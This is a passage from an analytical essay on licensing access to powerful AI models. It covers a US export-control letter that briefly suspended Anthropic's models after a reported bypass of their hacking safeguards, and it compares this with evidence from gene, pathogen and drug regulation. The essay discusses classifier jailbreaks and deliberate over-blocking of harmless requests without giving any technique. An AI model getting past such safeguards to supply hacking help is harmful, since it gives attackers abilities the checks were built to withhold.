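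That included foreigners living in the United States, some of them Anthropic's own employees. Americans could still lawfully use the models, but Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone. It had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an article by lawyers who represented one of Anthropic's customers in a lawsuit over the letter.

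Lutnick's letter gave the reason that the models could end up with military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the safeguards. The company said that if the government made every developer withdraw models over findings like this, nearly all new releases would stop.

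The administration blamed Anthropic for failing to respond seriously when Amazon raised its concerns. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, faced questions about the decision at a House hearing. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House. Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks.

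### How serious the bypass was

The letter's effect on safety depends largely on whether Amazon's technique gave Fable's users anything they couldn't get elsewhere. If it didn't, withdrawing the model did little to protect against that technique.

Anthropic gave other models the tasks from Amazon's report. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. All eight models Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If these tests are right, a Chinese intelligence service could have done the same work with a model made in China. Lawyers at Spencer Fane noted that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

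Fable's design helps explain how a real bypass could be fairly harmless. Smaller AI systems called classifiers watch each conversation and block requests that look like dangerous hacking. Anthropic deliberately set them to also block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. Somebody who gets past the classifiers may reach only the harmless work in that margin. A universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities, would be much worse, but Anthropic said nobody had found one for Fable.

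Still, officials had some reason to worry about more than the flaws in Amazon's report. Only the safeguards kept Fable's users from Mythos's abilities, and Anthropic itself thought people would probably find universal jailbreaks eventually. Anthropic was also judging its own product while losing business every day the product stayed offline.

The best independent opinion would come from CAISI, the Commerce Department body that Kessler named when lawmakers asked who had assessed the risk. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This is hard to reconcile with an emergency. But CAISI may have finished testing after the letter went out, and even strong safeguards can be too weak for a very dangerous model.

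### How the models came back

Mythos returned before Fable. In a second letter on 26 June, two weeks after the first, Lutnick exempted a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The letter left the restrictions on Fable in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes Lutnick's finding that there were now "appropriate safeguards" for "certain trusted partners".

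The model with fewer safeguards came back sooner because officials could check the list of named organisations allowed to use it. Nobody could check all the users of Fable, so Fable's return depended on fixing its safeguards.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The company admitted that the classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it, and Fable was available to users worldwide again the next day.

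The letter of 30 June came with conditions. According to Spencer Fane's lawyers, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on how it releases present and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department could bring back the licence requirement "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its promises. In its announcement, Anthropic also offered the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and computing power for research.

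The letter allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos faster than it did. At the start of July, only some American organisations had regained access, and Anthropic was still consulting the government about the other Glasswing partners at home and abroad. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to serve those partners, but it had promised to cooperate on releases, and the department could easily reimpose the requirement with another letter.

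Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology, asked the company to limit the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. OpenAI had already spent a month showing the model to officials.

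On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had to approve each of about 20 partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* instead said that the company had shared the partners' names with the government. Only an approval requirement would let officials refuse a customer. OpenAI added that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

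| Model | What the government did | Access during the restriction | How the restriction ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Required a licence for foreign users from 12 June | Nobody outside Anthropic at first, then listed organisations from 26 June | Licence requirement withdrawn on 30 June, with wider access still under discussion |
| Claude Fable 5 | Required a licence for foreign users from 12 June | No customers | Back worldwide on 1 July, with a new classifier |
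| GPT-5.6 | Asked for a limited launch, which took place on 26 June | About 20 partners | OpenAI planned a general release within weeks |

By 10 August, OpenAI was treating GPT-5.6 Sol as its ordinary model.

### The legal argument

An export usually involves sending something to another country, but American law also counts some transfers inside the United States. For example, a company that gives controlled technology to a foreign employee in California has made a "deemed export". Lutnick's letter applied these rules to people who typed questions into a model running on somebody else's computer.

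The letter relied on two provisions, according to an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the Commerce Department to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows BIS to tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

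Mayer Brown found several problems with using them this way. The law defines "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter didn't identify any such item. The government had tried to control model weights in a January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, but it had never treated a model itself as controlled technology.

Controlling remote use was the bigger novelty. A customer of Fable receives answers but never gets the weights or the source code. BIS had published advice in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software in this way is not an export, and companies had relied on that advice. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote use. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS doesn't already have that power. The bill is suggestive evidence but not proof, because legislators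 sometimes spell out a power that an agency already has to settle a dispute about it.

The letter's licence requirement was also much broader than the danger it described. The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, including China and Russia, but the letter required a licence for a programmer in Canada.

The department can reasonably argue from the law's purpose. A foreign spy agency that can use Mythos to find flaws in American software gets much of the benefit of owning a copy, so controlling only the weights would leave a large gap. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for its fear of foreign military intelligence. But filling a gap in a law is usually Congress's job. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported that developers and their customers were worried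 about how far the government would now go.

Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same abilities, and whether anyone had asked Anthropic to fix the problem first. They also asked whether the department had followed the steps the 2018 act requires before it controls an emerging technology, which include consulting other agencies and notifying the public.

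In July, Kessler told the House committee that no other departments had reviewed the decision to require Anthropic to get a licence, and that is-informed letters did not need such a review. The State, Defense and Energy departments do review applications for export licences. So if Anthropic had applied for a licence, more departments would have reviewed its application than had reviewed the decision to require it.

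### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American company that builds software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. Some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. Legion said it had lost its main development tool "instantaneously" and called the harm "existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. In *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, the company asked the court to cancel the order and forbid its enforcement. Its central claim was that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

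*Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped its case after the government withdrew the licence requirement. The government never had to defend its reading of the law to a judge, so the legal question remains open and the government can use the same reading again.

Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut down commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026)). She was arguing for her client, and "without evidence" is an overstatement, because the government had at least Amazon's report. But she was right that customers got no warning.

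The letter was addressed to Anthropic, but a customer brought this case. Anthropic needed the same officials to restore its products, and while the lawsuit was pending it said it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter. A developer in that position has a strong reason to negotiate instead of suing, so courts may seldom decide whether such letters are lawful, particularly if each restriction lasts only a few weeks.

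### The unpublished framework

The executive order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary review. Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted a settled process instead of model-by-model decisions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Days before the deadline, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) noted that nobody outside government knew how the review would work, which models it would cover or whether it would really be voluntary.

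The administration finished the framework on time but didn't publish it. According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, a White House official confirmed on 3 August that it was final and that companies would discuss it at a meeting the next day. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

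The White House framework for testing AI models was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still secret on 13 October, when the legal journal Lawfare published *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Adam Conner asked which models the framework covers, who can read it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain because its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the June release.

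There seems to be less reason to keep the review procedure secret than the classified test. The government could publish how long a review takes, who makes the decision and what a developer can do if it disagrees, without revealing anything useful to a hacker.

Meanwhile, officials still had a say in who could use the most powerful tools, and by early December they were helping Anthropic review applicants for its highest tier of cyber access.

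### Whether this was a licensing system

Transformer argued in June that the administration had in practice created a licensing regime, and "the worst version of one". In its view, officials had wanted Fable withdrawn from everyone and used export law because they knew Anthropic couldn't separate foreigners from Americans. Conner also called the later arrangements a "de facto" licensing system. The administration maintained that review remained voluntary, as the order said.

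The letter of 12 June imposed a state licence by the usual definition, because it made serving a foreign user without permission unlawful, and violations could bring criminal penalties. It applied to two models for 18 days. The restriction on GPT-5.6 was not legally binding, because the White House only requested it.

But OpenAI received that request two weeks after Anthropic had lost its newest products. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the order's procedure. Companies that heard this may reasonably treat the voluntary review as compulsory.

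In June the government had the power to refuse access, but it lacked most of the other parts of a licensing system. Drug companies know what kind of evidence the regulator wants before they apply, whereas Anthropic didn't know what would trigger a restriction or what would end one. The letter that ended the restriction set no standard for reimposing it and gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The company was in much the same position as an applicant rejected from its own cyber programme, who can only come back with better evidence.

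Anthropic has proposed some criteria for the next case, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. They would score each jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take the user beyond tools that are already available?
- How many kinds of attack does it unlock?
- How much skill and effort does an attacker need to use it?
- How easily can other people find it?

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on at least the first two. A government could use a scale like this, but it would want its own experts to do the scoring, since a developer benefits from low scores.

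The June letters show that a government can act as fast as a company. Fable was offline within four days of its release, and Anthropic had an exemption for some Mythos users two weeks later. This seems to weaken Carlson's argument that markets move faster than states. But the department was fast because it skipped consultation and published no standard, and it acted only after customers had begun to depend on the model. A review before release would have been slower but much less disruptive. The letter also worked only because Anthropic had never published the models' weights.

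Nobody can tell whether the 18 days prevented an attack, because there is no way to know who would have misused Fable during that time. It is also unclear whether officials acted mainly out of concern for safety. The administration was already in a wider dispute with Anthropic, which made its motives look suspect, but the request to OpenAI suggests that it was worried about more than one company. It treated OpenAI more gently, though OpenAI had shown officials its model in advance and agreed to wait.

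## Slower progress and people wrongly refused

Carlson concedes that any licence may slow progress and shut out people who would have done no harm. She answers both objections by comparing AGI to WMD, and doesn't estimate how large either effect would be. But her table of dangers includes the "opportunity cost" of never creating strong AI, such as deaths from an engineered germ that a good AI could have helped to stop. A licence that slows useful work can therefore lead to deaths as well as financial losses.

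AI licences are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on research. The best substitutes are studies of restrictions on genes, laboratory mice, dangerous germs and new drugs.

### What a company's licence did to gene research

Carlson praises the Human Genome Project as a public programme that private competition improved. The same competition shows what a market licence can cost.

In 1998 a new company, Celera, set out to sequence the human genome (read its full genetic code) within three years. The public project soon moved its finishing date from 2005 to 2003. Celera published an incomplete draft in 2001 and stopped there. By 2003 the public project had sequenced every gene in that draft. In the meantime, Celera controlled the data on 1,682 genes, about 6% of the total.

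Anyone could look at Celera's data after agreeing not to sell or redistribute it, and academics could use it freely for non-commercial research. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access. A company that wanted to turn a gene into a product also had to negotiate a licence, even though everybody knew the data would be public by 2003.

In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2010), the economist Heidi Williams compared Celera's genes with others sequenced in the same year. She found that by 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene and 2.1 on each of the others. About 3% of Celera's genes had led to a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others.

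That gap exaggerates the effect of the licence, because the public project chose to start with genes of known medical value. So Williams also looked at what happened to the same genes once they became public, and compared the 1,047 Celera genes that the public project reached in 2002 with the 635 it reached in 2003. The second comparison is much fairer, because scientists' earlier interest in a gene did not predict which year the project reached it. She concluded that Celera's terms had reduced later research and products by 20 to 30%.

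Researchers don't seem to have made up the lost time. Genes that became public in 2003 soon attracted as many new papers per year as those from 2002, but less was still known about them several years later. The results are consistent with each extra year under licence setting research back by one year.

Williams did not judge whether the world would have been better off without Celera. If the company's challenge made the public project finish two years early, the gain could easily outweigh the damage from its licence. She suggested that paying Celera a lump sum to release the data might have worked better. A government could similarly pay an AI company to serve every hospital, but this would solve only the problem of price. AI companies also refuse people they consider dangerous.

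Celera's case is a good guide to licensing a component that other developers need and can't get elsewhere, like the self-programming algorithm in Carlson's example. Restricting a hosted model would probably do less harm, because a refused customer can often use a weaker public model, whereas a scientist studying a gene has no substitute for it. Licensing AI would also prevent some attacks, while nearly all the lost gene research was harmless.

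### What happened when a licence became easier

The chemical company DuPont controlled the patents on two methods of engineering laboratory mice, called Cre-lox and Onco. Scientists had to buy costly licences and send the company yearly reports on their research. The American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016) describes how the US National Institutes of Health negotiated much easier terms for academics in 1998 and 1999. Academics then needed only a one-page form and a small fee for the mouse.

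*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) tracked citations to more than 2,000 papers, each introducing a different mouse. About a tenth of the mice came from DuPont's two methods. The rest came from methods whose terms had not changed, so citations to those papers showed what would probably have happened without the agreements. According to Williams, citations to the DuPont mice rose by 20 to 40% relative to the others.

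Most of the extra citations came from scientists or institutions that had not used the mouse before, and they often used it to study new subjects. The old terms had therefore harmed newcomers most. A laboratory that already has a licence can continue its usual work, but one with an untested idea may not pay a high price to test it. Easier access also did not reduce the creation of new mice, so there was no sign that it discouraged inventors.

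An AI company that asks for proof of an established security programme probably excludes some newcomers in the same way. But unlike mouse researchers, who welcome unexpected uses of a mouse, a company that licenses out a hacking tool has good reason to fear unexpected uses of its product.

### What a government's rules did to germ research

After the 2001 attacks, Congress tightened the rules for American laboratories that hold dangerous germs. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT act and the 2002 bioterrorism preparedness act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) counted papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after the change, using *Klebsiella*, a more ordinary bacterium, as a control.

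Graber's *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research* reports that scientists published 17 papers on anthrax per million dollars of funding before the laws and three afterwards. For Ebola the number fell from 14 to six, and for the control it stayed the same. The average cost of an anthrax paper therefore rose from about $59,000 to about $333,000.

Scientists in Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* complain of having to record exact volumes even when they move germs from one container to another in the same laboratory. Lisa Hensley, an army virologist, said she waited about a month for clearance to enter a top-security laboratory in 1998, but that new staff were now waiting six to nine months to enter a laboratory one level below, where they trained for the top level. The army's own rules, which go beyond the law, probably caused part of that delay.

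However, the field grew after 2002, with more scientists publishing on these germs and more organisations working together. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010) reports no gatekeeping by a few institutions and no large departure of scientists, both of which critics had predicted, though Dias and colleagues did find a higher turnover of authors. Work with foreign scientists increased for Ebola but fell for anthrax. The fall was only in anthrax research that did not require live, virulent bacteria, so the rules may have discouraged some of the safest work.

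The laws probably didn't cause all of the rise in costs. The government greatly increased funding for this research at about the same time, and a sudden increase often pays for buildings, equipment and weaker projects before it produces many papers. A comparison with *Klebsiella* research can't separate the effect of the laws from that of the funding unless *Klebsiella* funding grew in the same way.

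A licence to use a hosted AI model would be much less of a burden than these laboratory rules. The provider can record what users do, and a hospital does not need guards or new walls to query the model. Developers licensed to hold the weights would need most of those precautions, but they would be a few large companies that can afford the expense. Slow clearance is the part of Hensley's story most likely to recur. A hospital gets little from its licence if a new security analyst has to wait six months to use the model.

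### What drug approval did to new drugs

The best-known estimate of the cost of approval regulation comes from Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Before 1962, the FDA could keep an unsafe drug off the American market, but it had at most 180 days to object. The 1962 amendments removed the time limit, required companies to prove that a drug worked, and gave the FDA more control over trials.

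Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with a new chemical formula each year between 1951 and 1962, and 16.1 each year between 1963 and 1970. But the number had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Sam Peltzman built a statistical model from 15 years of earlier data, based mainly on the size of the drug market. He used it to estimate that the number would have recovered to about 41 a year without the law, and therefore blamed the law for the loss of about 25 new drugs a year. If the number had instead stayed at 27, the law would have caused a loss of only about 11 a year.

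A comparison with Britain supports the larger estimate, because a worldwide shortage of ideas would have affected both countries. The United States got 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

Patients lose nothing when a useless drug is kept off the market, so Peltzman also tried to estimate the value of the missing drugs. He used changes in demand to estimate how much patients had wasted on drugs that disappointed them, and concluded that the law cost them far more by keeping out good drugs than it saved them on bad ones. The net effect was like a tax of 5 to 10% on drug purchases.

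That figure leaves out safety, which Peltzman covered in a separate, longer study. It mostly measures the cost of requiring proof that a drug works on top of an existing safety rule. The FDA had already used that safety rule to keep thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in Europe, off the American market. An AI licence would be closer to the safety rule, because the government would judge whether a model was dangerous, not how well it worked.

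McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a comment on Peltzman's paper under the same title, and economists have returned to the subject since. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, agreed that tighter regulation was a major reason for the rising cost and risk of developing drugs. A recent follow-up, *Peltzman Revisited*, argues that the faster approval of vaccines in 2020 had enormous net benefits for health and the wider economy. This is good evidence that a regulator's speed matters, but the case for speed is unusually strong in a pandemic.

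An AI review should take less time than a drug trial, because testers don't have to wait months to see how patients respond. But a good drug can sell for decades, while a rival may overtake a frontier model within months, so a one-year review would use up most of the model's useful life. A deadline like the old 180-day one would therefore help an AI developer even more than a drug company, though it would have to be much shorter.

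### When a delay pays

A simple rule can weigh these costs against the danger. A delay is worthwhile if

fall in the chance of harm × size of the harm > benefit lost.

Suppose delaying a model by a month costs the public $500 million in lost benefits, and the feared attack would do $100 billion of damage. The delay is then worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of the attack by more than 0.5 percentage points ($500 million divided by $100 billion). These figures are illustrative, as are those in the table, which assumes that a year's delay costs twelve times as much as a month's.

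| Size of the harm | Fall needed to justify one month | Fall needed to justify one year |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 5 percentage points | 60 percentage points |
| $100 billion | 0.5 percentage points | 6 percentage points |
| $1 trillion | 0.05 percentage points | 0.6 percentage points |

It is therefore very hard to justify a long delay for fear of an attack on the scale of NotPetya, which did about $10 billion of damage, and much easier to justify a short delay for fear of a pandemic.

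The fall in the chance of harm has to be net of any rise the delay causes. Suppose a month's delay reduces the chance of a $100 billion attack by 0.8 percentage points because fewer criminals have the model, but raises it by 0.4 points because hospitals don't have it either. The net fall of 0.4 points is worth $400 million, so the delay is no longer worth a cost of $500 million. Critics of the germ rules made a similar argument: according to *Pathogen Security*, two scientists, Casadevall and Relman, worried that the rules could hold back research on countermeasures and leave society more vulnerable.

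If defenders don't use the month, the chance of an attack hardly falls, but the benefits may still be permanently lost, as the year of gene research seems to have been.

American courts use a similar rule, the Hand formula, under which a person was careless if they skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the chance of an accident times the damage. Jiawei Zhang (2024), in *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition*, recommends a version of it for lawsuits over what chatbots write, but opposes licensing chatbots. Zhang argues that competition among chatbots, newspapers and other sources can correct much of the bias and misinformation, and that a licence would weaken this competition. This is a reasonable argument against licensing models over factual errors, but it does not apply to a model that breaks into computers, because competing sources can't undo a break-in.

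### When slowing down is the aim

The rule counts slower progress as a drawback, but some people want AI to develop more slowly. If developers were going to build a dangerous model in 12 months, and researchers needed 18 months to learn how to control it, a six-month delay would be valuable even if it prevented no attacks in the meantime.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a more deliberate pace in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for others. A slower pace would cost the company sales but could also protect its position as one of the leaders, so Amodei's support may not be unselfish.

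A licence meant to slow AI progress has to apply to training. A licence for access mainly slows users, who are usually not the people building the next model. Hospitals waited for Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026 while Anthropic went on to finish Mythos 5. An access licence could even make the problem worse if it kept safety researchers from the models they needed to study.

### A million applicants

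People wrongly refused are easy to overlook because a screen that sounds accurate can still refuse many of them. Suppose 1,000,000 people apply to use a powerful model and 100 of them are malicious. A screen that catches 95% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses only 2% of the rest would still turn away about 20,000 legitimate applicants.

Suppose one million people apply for access to AGI, and 100 of them are malicious. A screening process stops 95 of the malicious applicants and lets in five, but it also refuses 2% of the 999,900 honest applicants, or 19,998 people. More than 99.5% of those refused have done nothing wrong, because so few applicants were malicious.

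That may still be worthwhile. If each wrongful refusal costs the applicant $1,000, the total is about $20 million, or roughly $210,000 for each malicious person stopped. This is worth it if each of them had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $1 billion of damage, because the expected damage would be $1 million. It is not worth it if the typical malicious applicant is a fraudster who would steal $10,000.

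The same screen does much better if fewer honest people apply.

| Applicants, including 100 malicious | Malicious people stopped | Honest people refused | Honest refusals for each malicious person stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 95 | 19,998 | 211 |
| 100,000 | 95 | 1,998 | 21 |
| 10,000 | 95 | 198 | 2 |

Screening therefore suits a specialised tool, such as a model with its hacking safeguards removed, far better than a general assistant that everybody wants. A 95% success rate is also optimistic, because malicious applicants can lie, borrow a respectable identity or pay somebody else to apply, while honest applicants have no reason to prepare so carefully. If the screen caught only half of the malicious applicants, it would refuse about 400 honest people for each malicious one it stopped.

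### Who gets refused

Wrongful refusals would not fall on people at random, because a licensor has to judge applicants by things it can check.

Nationality is the easiest test to apply. American rules on dangerous germs bar "restricted persons", including non-resident foreigners from certain countries and Americans with criminal records, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Module 1.0*. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic went further and required a licence for foreigners of every nationality.

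Excluding a nationality is a crude way to find malicious people. Suppose that 100,000 of the million applicants come from a country that the government distrusts, and that 20 of the 100 malicious applicants are among them. Those applicants would be more than twice as likely to be malicious as everyone else. But refusing them all would stop 20 malicious people and 99,980 honest ones, about 5,000 honest people for each malicious one. The imaginary screen refused less than a twentieth as many honest people for each malicious person it stopped.

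Applying for a license is a heavier burden for small firms, because much of the cost is the same for everyone. If the paperwork and security checks cost $20,000, a company with 1,000 employees pays $20 per employee and a company with ten pays $2,000. Drug regulation seems to have had this effect. Grabowski and Vernon found that innovation became more concentrated in large multinational companies as the rules tightened. Peltzman noticed that companies also turned to bigger markets, perhaps to spread the fixed cost over more sales. Important new drugs entered markets that averaged 1.82% of all prescriptions before the law and 3.49% afterwards. An AI company facing the same pressure might vet large hospital chains before rural clinics.

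Independent researchers often can't supply the evidence. They may have no employer to vouch for them, no company registration and no security department. Applicants from poorer countries may lack the same evidence, or have documents that a licensor in California can't verify. They may also suspect that safety is an excuse for keeping them behind, as many countries suspected of restrictions on nuclear technology before the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised them its peaceful use.

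Other countries can respond with restrictions of their own. Hensley told Grant that foreign governments had copied the American germ rules, which made their scientists hesitant to share samples. She had been trying for nine months to get a German institute's sample of the virus that killed an American soldier in Afghanistan.

### Why a useful refusal can still be unjust

A government could rightly reply that an honest person who is refused also benefits from living in a safer world. This may be enough to justify the refusal when the danger is very great and the person loses little. But only the few who are refused bear the harm of a policy that benefits everyone.

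The reason for the refusal matters too. An applicant refused for not securing an account, or for a hacking conviction, is being held responsible for a choice, while someone refused because of their passport is being penalised for what other people might do and can't improve the application. Foreigners also have no vote in the country that wrote the rule. If the licence is necessary, the people it protects owe those it wrongly excludes at least a serious attempt to correct mistakes and a share in the benefits, such as free repairs for the flaws that licensed users find.

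### Fewer and cheaper mistakes

The most useful remedy is to offer different levels of access, as Anthropic and OpenAI already do. If the 19,998 honest people in the example can still use a version with more safeguards, each refusal harms them much less. A researcher could also start at a low level and gain more access by building a record of responsible use, which would help people who have no employer to vouch for them. The highest level would then have few applicants, which is when screening works best.

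Licensors should also publish their criteria, so that applicants know what to prepare and can see whether the licensor treats them consistently. Criminals would read the criteria too, but faking a verified employer is harder than learning that one is required. Regulators can also publish how they decide what to restrict. *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation* concerns a structured method for deciding which germs belong on the American list. An AI agency could score abilities similarly, so that an ordinary coding assistant doesn't fall under the same rules as a tool for attacking power grids.

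Appeals would correct many of the remaining mistakes, but they would also let some malicious people in. Suppose every refused applicant in the example appeals, and a more careful reviewer clears 90% of the honest people and 10% of the malicious ones. About 18,000 honest people would get access, along with nine or ten malicious ones. This is probably a good trade-off for a tool that helps with ordinary hacking, but probably not for one that helps design a contagious germ, where the reviewer should demand much stronger evidence. In both cases, applicants need reasons for the refusal, a reviewer who did not make the first decision, and a deadline for the answer.

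Finally, restrictions should expire unless the licensor can justify renewing them. Open models have recently matched the hacking abilities of closed ones after roughly four to seven months, so a rule that still restricted the same ability after two years would mostly inconvenience honest people. Refusals should expire too, since a small firm may have improved its security in the meantime. A restriction can still do harm before it expires. Research on Celera's genes suffered even though everyone knew when the data would become public. But expiry dates require the licensor to show that the danger still exists, rather than requiring every refused applicant to prove that it has passed.

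## Whether companies or governments are safer holders of the power to license

Published criteria, appeals and expiry dates restrain a licensor only if it follows them, and it may have reasons not to. A company might refuse a rival, for example, or an official might favour a friend. Carlson proposes spreading the power among many private owners, so that anyone trying to corrupt the system would have to win over most of them. Whether that works depends on how many owners must agree to grant a licence.

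### One approval or several

Suppose each licensor has a 5% chance of admitting a given dangerous applicant, through corruption or carelessness, and a 10% chance of refusing a given honest one for a bad reason, such as rivalry. If the licensors make mistakes independently, these invented figures give very different results under three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Chance that the dangerous applicant gets in | Chance that the honest applicant gets nothing |
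|---|---|---|
| One licensor | 5% | 10% |
| Five licensors, any of which can approve | 23% | 0.001% |
| Five licensors, three of which must approve | 0.1% | 0.9% |

When any of the five can approve, a dangerous applicant can try each in turn, and the chance that at least one says yes is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Competition therefore protects honest applicants very well but makes corruption more dangerous. Requiring three of the five to agree does much better than a single licensor at both approving honest applicants and rejecting dangerous ones, and Carlson's ledger could require such a vote. Her claim holds for the system she designed, but not for the current market, where Anthropic and OpenAI each decide alone.

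Governments can use votes too. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has five commissioners, and no more than three may belong to the same party. That protection is weaker if a president can dismiss commissioners, as President Trump dismissed one in June 2025.

The arithmetic also fails when the licensors share an interest or face the same pressure. Five AI companies might all refuse to license a start-up that wanted to compete with them, and one government might pressure all five at once.

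### How an industry captures its regulator

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator's decisions come to serve the interests of the firms it regulates. The economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account, argues that an industry usually acquires regulation for its own benefit. Firms can ask the state for subsidies or fixed prices, but Stigler thought any industry with enough political power would also try to keep out new competitors.

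Companies can capture a regulator without bribing anyone. Suppose a licensing rule keeps out rivals and so costs each of 100 million customers $10 a year. The three licensed companies share that $1 billion, so each can afford to hire lobbyists and send experts to every hearing. No customer will spend a day fighting the rule to save $10. Officials then hear mostly from the companies, depend on them for information and may hope to work for them later.

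Stigler's examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new major airline since its creation in 1938. On this theory, an AI company could welcome a costly licence because the cost would hurt smaller rivals more. *Freedom First*, from the libertarian group The Advocates, likewise predicts that AI rules will become a "moat" around the largest firms.

But concentrated interests don't always win. Congress ended most economic regulation of airlines in 1978, although most large airlines opposed the change. AI companies also want different things. In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia organised an open letter against limits on open-weight models, which run on its chips. OpenAI and Google signed late, and Anthropic, which has never released such a model, did not sign. In *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) accused Anthropic of wanting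 to ban everything that makes those models good. Such a ban would handicap Anthropic's cheapest competitors, whether or not Anthropic believed it was necessary.

Anthropic's proposal for a federal law fits Stigler's theory less well. The framework behind it would cover only developers of very large models, and only if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Start-ups would be exempt, so the law would do little to protect large developers from new competitors. A company can still shape a law to suit itself in other ways, such as by limiting officials' power over it.

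### When the licensor competes with its customer

A company that licenses its own model doesn't need to capture a regulator to keep out a rival. It can just refuse to sell.

On 28 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed 12 November as the shut-off date. Cursor makes a programming tool that lets users choose among several companies' models. SpaceX, which had bought Cursor, also owns the maker of Grok, which competes with OpenAI's models.

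OpenAI had a reasonable case for cutting off Cursor. Few firms willingly supply a rival's subsidiary, and a rival that handles millions of a model's answers could learn from them or use them to train a copy. But Cursor's product and users were the same as before the sale, and if OpenAI feared copying, it could have first tried audits or limits on how Cursor stored the answers. The harm was probably modest, since Cursor's users could still turn to other models and had eleven weeks to switch.

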